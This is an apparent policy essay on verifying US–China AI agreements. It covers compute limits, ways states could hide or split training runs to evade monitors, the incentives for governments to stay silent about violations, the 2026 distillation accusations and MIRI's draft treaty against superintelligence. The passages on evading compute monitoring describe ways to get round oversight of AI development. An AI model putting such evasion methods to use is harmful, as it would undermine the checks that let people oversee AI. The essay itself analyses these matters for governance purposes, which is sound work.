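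In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote international cooperation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

The United States and China have not gone as far with each other. According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they agreed at a September summit in Washington to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

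In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He was inconsistent about which decisions this covered, first saying "any military decisions" and then only launching a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It would be hard to accuse either country of breaking this understanding, because nobody has said what would count as a breach.

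### Daley's example

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, has described a more demanding agreement. The United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. Any other run above that size would be illegal. AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with lists of each country's chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

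The agreement would aim to prevent surprises, but would still let both countries build powerful models. Daley thinks it could work only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a country that expected this would have no reason to warn its rival.

Daley asks whether states could verify such an agreement, but not whether a government that caught a violation would say so. The steps from his example to a government staying silent are mostly inference. Suppose American intelligence suspects China of an undeclared run. The reasoning would be much the same if China suspected the United States.

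### Runs that look legal

Companies and governments use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work. Daley draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of how the civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the building around it may hold commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but one site may serve ordinary customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

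Beijing could therefore admit that a data centre was busy but say it was doing permitted work. The Soviet Union used its civilian research organisation, Biopreparat, in much the same way. A government that did not want a confrontation would have a reasonable excuse for accepting Beijing's explanation.

A country could also split a training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Suppose that the limit is 100 units of computation and China trains one model at four sites, using 30 units at each, for a total of 120. If American analysts can prove only that three of the sites were working together, they have proved a run of 90, which is legal, although they may be confident that the fourth was involved. Officials could then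 honestly record a "concern" and take no further action. Russia's missile tests caused a similar problem, because each looked permissible until analysts put them together.

Daley points out that a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it can leave evidence before the model is finished. This would make a careless violation harder to overlook than a secret germ laboratory. But a government that meant to cheat would probably spread the work out. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be difficult to find, and would rather track the chips from the factory.

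### A limit that stops measuring the danger

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. If efficiency doubles every year, then two years after signing a treaty that limits training runs to 100 units, a country could use 50 units to build a model that its negotiators had expected to need 200. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities when they use more computation to answer a question, without any new training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors may prove that a run stayed below a limit without showing that the limit reduces the risk.

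If legal runs already produce models more capable than the treaty's drafters had in mind, a leader could excuse a real breach, such as an undeclared run of 110 units, as a technicality. Saying so in public would also mean admitting that the treaty was out of date, which its sponsors might want to avoid. The American officials who had oversold the limits on Soviet missiles were in a similar position when the SS-19 appeared.

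The excuse would be weaker under Daley's agreement than under a simple cap on computation. His agreement is meant to give warning, so hiding a run defeats its purpose even if the resulting model is ordinary. That is a good legal argument for calling the breach material.

### Evidence from spies and insiders

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think a government could use the human methods with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

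Early evidence of a violation would probably come from an employee or an intelligence agency, but both sources have weaknesses. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and other countries find it hard to check an intelligence agency's claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations without its cooperation.

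Protecting the source could be a stronger reason for silence here than it was with the Russian missile. Perhaps only a small team would know the true size of a training run, so publishing the figure could identify the informant. If the evidence was a stolen computer log, publishing it would show that Washington had broken into a Chinese company's network, and Beijing could turn the dispute into one about hacking. But as in the Russian case, protecting the source would not explain a failure to complain in private or to ask the secretariat to inspect the site.

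The secretariat's own records would be easier to discuss openly, since both governments would already know how it had obtained them. But a run that China was trying to hide would be missing from those records.

### The same run found early and late

Suppose the undeclared training run takes 120 days and American intelligence discovers it on day 40. China can still comply with much of the agreement by stopping, declaring the run and letting monitors in before resuming. The United States would get its warning late, but before the model was finished.

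Now suppose the discovery comes on day 150. By then the model is finished, and China has copied it to other computers. China could delete the model in front of inspectors, but they could not be sure no copy was left. Daley writes that an agreement that detects a run at this stage provides "information, not a warning".

Carnegie and Carson's rule favours silence only when the violator will not back down and others would react to the news. The earlier invented numbers show how much the date of discovery matters. The United States values each country's compliance at 10, and hiding the violation costs it 2. If China refuses to reverse the violation, publicity makes a third country more likely to cheat by 0.5, which costs the United States 5. Let s be the probability that publicity makes China stop and declare the run. Publicity pays when

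10s + 2 > 5(1 − s)

This is true when s is greater than 0.2. On day 40, s might be 0.5. The left side is then 7 and the right side 2.5, so Washington should speak. On day 150, s might be only 0.05. The left side is then 2.5 and the right side 4.75, so Washington should keep quiet. The violation is the same in both cases, and the conclusion changes only because Washington discovered it later.

Governments may act too slowly to benefit from discovering a violation early. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even President Reagan's quick public accusation over the Krasnoyarsk radar took about six months. Private diplomacy takes time too. Shevardnadze flatly denied the germ weapons programme 79 days after the first joint protest. If Washington complained on day 40 of such a project and Beijing took as long to answer, the reply would arrive on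 day 119. Officials who preferred to say nothing could keep asking for more analysis until the project was over, then argue that publicity could no longer do any good.

The argument for silence on day 150 has serious weaknesses. A finished model is valuable mainly when someone uses it, and using it might reveal its existence, for example through an unusually capable cyberattack. If China will certainly not reverse the violation, then by the earlier calculation, hiding it is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a leak exceeds one third.

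The gain from the violation may also not last as long as the model does. China would need data centres to run the model at scale and to train the next one, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitors could watch how a country uses its models as well as how it trains them. Other companies might build a better model within a year. Even if China cannot undo the first run, exposing it on day 150 could make a second violation harder and give other countries time to prepare their defences.

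### The fear of restarting a race

Governments already worry that restraint on AI will make them fall behind. Baker and colleagues report that American technology lobbyists have argued that strict safety rules would give up the country's lead over China, and that Chinese officials have backed away from their own stricter proposals. When Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, he also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

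In that climate, news of an undeclared Chinese run could lead Congress and American companies to demand an end to the agreement. A president who thought the agreement was still worth having might therefore keep quiet. Daley's example has two parties, so the United States would be the country most likely to react, as it was in the SALT disputes. Daley says a working agreement would also need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Those states might start secret runs of their own if they learned that China had got away with one.

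Keeping quiet about a Chinese violation would protect the agreement, but American companies would go on following a rule that China was breaking. That may be tolerable if a lead in AI soon disappears. But if one undeclared training run could give China a lasting advantage, silence would be reckless, because the United States would lose time it needed to respond. Fear of a race is therefore a better reason to overlook a minor violation than a major one.

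### Interests at home

A state that detects a violation may stay silent because its own runs could be challenged. None of these researchers discusses this reason, but it follows from the difficulty of counting. To show that China's four sites had carried out a single run, Washington might have to argue for a broad definition of a run that included preparatory experiments. Suppose an American company had not declared a run of 95 units because it was below the limit. If the broad definition added 10 units of experiments, the American run would also be a violation. After the Krasnoyarsk dispute, American officials would have reason to expect China to accuse them in return.

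Companies could press the government either to expose a violation or to overlook it. One that wanted to train larger models in secret would welcome proof that China was cheating, because it could use the news to attack the agreement. A company that benefited from the agreement, or that earned a lot of money in China, might prefer the government to settle the matter quietly. Punishing the violator would also mean losing trade with it.

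Companies might also hold the evidence. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to do much of the work of carrying out an agreement, and says each has its own secrets and incentives. Chinese customers have been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice Washington moved to restrict in November. A cloud provider could be the first to notice that several customers were really working on one model, and might not want to lose their business by asking questions. A government can then miss a violation without having decided to overlook it.

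### Secrecy, doubt and demands for proof

Daley's central argument is that attempts to verify an AI agreement could make verification harder. He starts from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020), which argues that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A state must reveal enough about its weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. Often no amount of access meets both conditions.

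To confirm the size of a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The answers would also show how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency, which sites did secret work, and how its leading companies trained their models. Even a series of summary reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, especially if an AI system compared them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. The inspected country would also have to consider what better AI systems might learn from the same data years later.

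A government that fears spying restricts monitors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials in the other country cite this doubt to demand stronger proof. That proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI may help monitors detect cheating, but it also helps them discover other secrets, so it can widen the disagreement between the two governments.

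This loop could encourage officials to stay silent in two ways, though Daley makes neither argument. Because of the doubt, they can find an innocent explanation whenever they want one. An official who reports a suspicious pattern can also expect Congress to demand inspections and Beijing to refuse them, and the agreement may then collapse. She might decide that a doubtful case is not worth the risk.

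The loop could also produce the opposite mistake. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement may treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. They would not want to play down a violation, and might announce one on evidence as weak as that for yellow rain.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls "filterability". Monitors would collect only what they needed to answer the compliance question, and the inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. He doubts this would stop all leaks, and says nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by building a data centre that both sides had checked and using it to analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

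## What would push governments to speak out about AI violations

If American officials thought that an undeclared Chinese training run could give China a lasting lead, they would have good reason to speak out early. They would need money from Congress and help from American companies and the countries that make chips, and they could hardly ask for either while keeping the evidence secret.

The earlier invented numbers show how large the danger has to be. On day 150, after China had finished and copied the model, publicity had only a 0.05 chance of making China reverse the violation, and silence came out ahead. Now add a loss D that the United States suffers unless China reverses it. With s as the probability of a reversal, publicity pays when

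(10 + D)s + 2 > 5(1 − s)

When s is 0.05, this is true if D is greater than 45. The United States valued each country's compliance at 10, so the new loss would have to be more than four and a half times as bad as losing one country's compliance. A lasting Chinese monopoly on the most powerful AI could well be that bad, but a model slightly ahead of its rivals would not be.

A frightened government might not speak out. It might start a secret training run of its own or sabotage China's, and in either case it would want to keep quiet about what it knew. The same fear could also prevent an agreement, because Daley's bargain works only if neither side expects a lasting monopoly.

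### Exposure by outsiders

A government may have little choice but to speak out when outsiders make accusations publicly. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation in April.

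Journalists found more evidence in Chinese researchers' own documents. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A later Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covered more than 300 documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and building 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

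An undeclared training run would be harder for outsiders to find. Distillation leaves records on the American companies' own computers, and the Chinese researchers presumably published their methods because they saw nothing to hide. A secret run would take place in Chinese data centres, and nobody would write a paper about it. Commercial satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but not what its chips are computing. An engineer who worked on the run would be a much better source.

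The chance of exposure grows with the number of outsiders who could leak, even if each is unlikely to. With the earlier figures, hiding a violation that China will not reverse stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds one third. If four outsiders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

### The accusation of September 2026

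On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

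This was far more detailed than the 2014 American charge about Russia's missile. The agencies listed which American models the companies used, roughly when, and which skills they wanted to copy. They also explained how the companies avoided detection, for example by spreading requests over several providers and buying access from grey-market resellers.

But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot are mostly assertions. They include no account records or samples of copied text that an outsider could check, and the only document they cite is DeepSeek's own technical report, for its claimed training costs. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used the listed models to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early that year. Perhaps they meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

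China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It called the accusations groundless, but defended distillation as a common practice and said that some American firms had distilled Chinese models. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies and said it was willing to hold talks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had already issued a denial and made the same defence when Washington accused Moonshot in the summer, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

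China's private response had been milder. In July American commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against any theft of intellectual property, an American official told Reuters. Publicity may have hardened Beijing's tone, but it put little progress at risk, because the regulators had made no concrete commitments in private.

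The agencies published their charge in the month President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, when a government might be expected to avoid a quarrel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit still went ahead and produced the agreement on an AI safety channel.

Rivalry probably made the accusation attractive at home. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that on the day the advisory came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The accusation gave American politicians a flattering explanation for China's progress, and it gave American companies an argument against cheaper rivals such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was gaining ground in the United States. That explanation is disputed. An American official told Reuters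 that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. This doesn't prove that the accusation won votes, but making it probably did the administration little harm.

Washington was more cautious about penalties. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which would have required American suppliers to get special licences to sell to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration then held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The committee had acted on national security grounds, not because of distillation. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government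 had not listed any of the model companies over distillation either.

In November Washington tightened its limits on chip exports, in the same week as another planned Trump–Xi meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Such limits could hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Washington had other reasons to restrict chips, so the new limits may not have been a punishment for distillation.

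The Chinese companies had not broken a treaty, so Washington had none to protect by staying silent. Distillation is not even illegal, and the agencies accused the companies of violating American firms' terms of use. Washington also had less reason to fear for its sources, because American companies had already published some of the evidence. The case shows that an approaching summit does not always keep a government quiet, but not whether Washington would be as frank if exposing China might end an agreement it wanted to keep.

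### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

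The draft treaty would make violations harder to play down in some ways. It treats any unauthorised run over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so officials could not easily excuse one as a technicality. A state that raises a concern must tell the accused state, the treaty's governing council and the head of its technical body. The accused state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, whereas the Soviet foreign minister took 79 days to deliver his flat denial in 1990.

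But the time limit starts only when a state complains, and the draft does not require any state to complain. A reluctant government could wait, just as the director of national intelligence could put off a formal determination under the 2017 law on the INF Treaty. Another article requires a state that discovers an illegal run to report it to the technical body and halt it, but it sets no deadline, and its wording fits runs on the state's own territory better than runs abroad.

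The governing council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, decides whether a state has committed a violation. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the council could act as a "neutral arbitrator", but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China would presumably each have to agree to a finding against itself. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site also needs the council's consensus, and the inspected country must approve the inspectors. The two governments might agree about a violation by a third country, but they would probably deadlock over each other's. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board, by contrast, could outvote Iran's supporters.

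The draft would also give intelligence agencies a strong reason to withhold evidence. The technical body must protect confidential information, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. Suppose an informant in a Chinese laboratory tells the CIA about an illegal run. If the CIA shares his report with the technical body, Beijing receives it too and can start looking for him. Scher and colleagues want each country to be able to check compliance for itself, which is reasonable between rivals. But this rule removes the secrecy that encouraged governments to share intelligence with nuclear inspectors.

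Whistleblowers would fare better. They could take their evidence directly to a foreign government, and the parties would have to offer them and their families asylum, though a Chinese engineer would still have to get out of China first. The draft would also void any contract term, such as a non-disclosure clause, that would stop them from reporting a violation.

If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A state may take such action without the council's approval if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The state should normally try measures such as sanctions first and must publish its reasons. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States could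 presumably block any criticism of its own strikes.

### Whether severe penalties would delay a finding

Automatic sanctions gave American presidents a reason to keep certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. The penalties MIRI proposes are not automatic, but officials would know that a finding against China might lead to an armed confrontation between nuclear powers.

The earlier formula for such cases assumed that missing a violation cost a government 1. Let it cost M instead. A false charge still costs 1, and c is now the expected cost of the confrontation that a finding might cause. Silence has an expected cost of pM, and a finding has an expected cost of (1 − p) + c. The government should make the finding when

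p > (1 + c)/(1 + M)

Suppose c is 1. A president who puts the harm from a missed violation at 1 as well will never prefer to make a finding, even if he is certain that China cheated. One who puts it at 9 should make the finding once he is more than 20 per cent sure. The same severe penalty could therefore silence a leader who doubts the danger but have little effect on one who believes in it.

Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the threat to accept limited military action, and they spell out the possibility of force because they think this will deter cheating. But a president who takes office ten years after the treaty may not share his predecessor's fears. The treaty's limit on training could also make him doubtful, because it is about a third of the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, and much stronger models are now in everyday use. Few officials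 would want to risk a war over a model that looked weaker than the ones they already use. Scher and colleagues answer that better algorithms could make a training run of that size dangerous, but officials would have to believe this before they had seen it happen.

Other objections concern the treaty as a whole. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, though they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. They also accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it. Koch and colleagues advise the United States not to set limits it is unwilling to enforce, which is especially relevant to a treaty that may depend on bombing data centres.

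### Daley's smaller penalties

Daley's agreement would ask less of both countries, since it would let them keep building powerful models. They would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and on its consequences. He wants a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, with monitoring during training so that a warning comes in time. The consequences would be graduated, and might include closer inspection or losing access to each other's markets.

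Smaller penalties should make it easier for governments to find that a partner has broken the treaty. If M is 1 and c falls to 0.2, a government needs to be only 60 per cent sure before it makes a finding. Agreeing on definitions in advance would also make it harder for officials to choose a milder label or demand an impossible standard of proof once they have a suspect.

Small penalties may not deter anyone. In the earlier example, cheating was worth 10 to a state and the chance of detection was 0.9. If the penalty is closer inspection, which sets the violator back 3, the expected penalty is only 2.7. Later penalties could be harsher, but a state that expected a lasting lead from a single run might finish the run before they took effect. Closing markets would also hurt companies in the accusing country, which might lobby against a finding.

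Daley does not settle who should judge ambiguous evidence, and says no technical protocol can. His jointly run secretariat would at least make it harder for one government to hide the records, but joint control could also lead to the deadlock that threatens MIRI's council.

Either agreement would do more to discourage silence if its technical staff could publish the facts before governments decided whether they amounted to a violation. One article of MIRI's draft similarly lets the technical body publish details from its tests of AI models if its head thinks this is necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. But the article covers models that countries have declared, not hidden ones, and either Washington or Beijing could veto publication.
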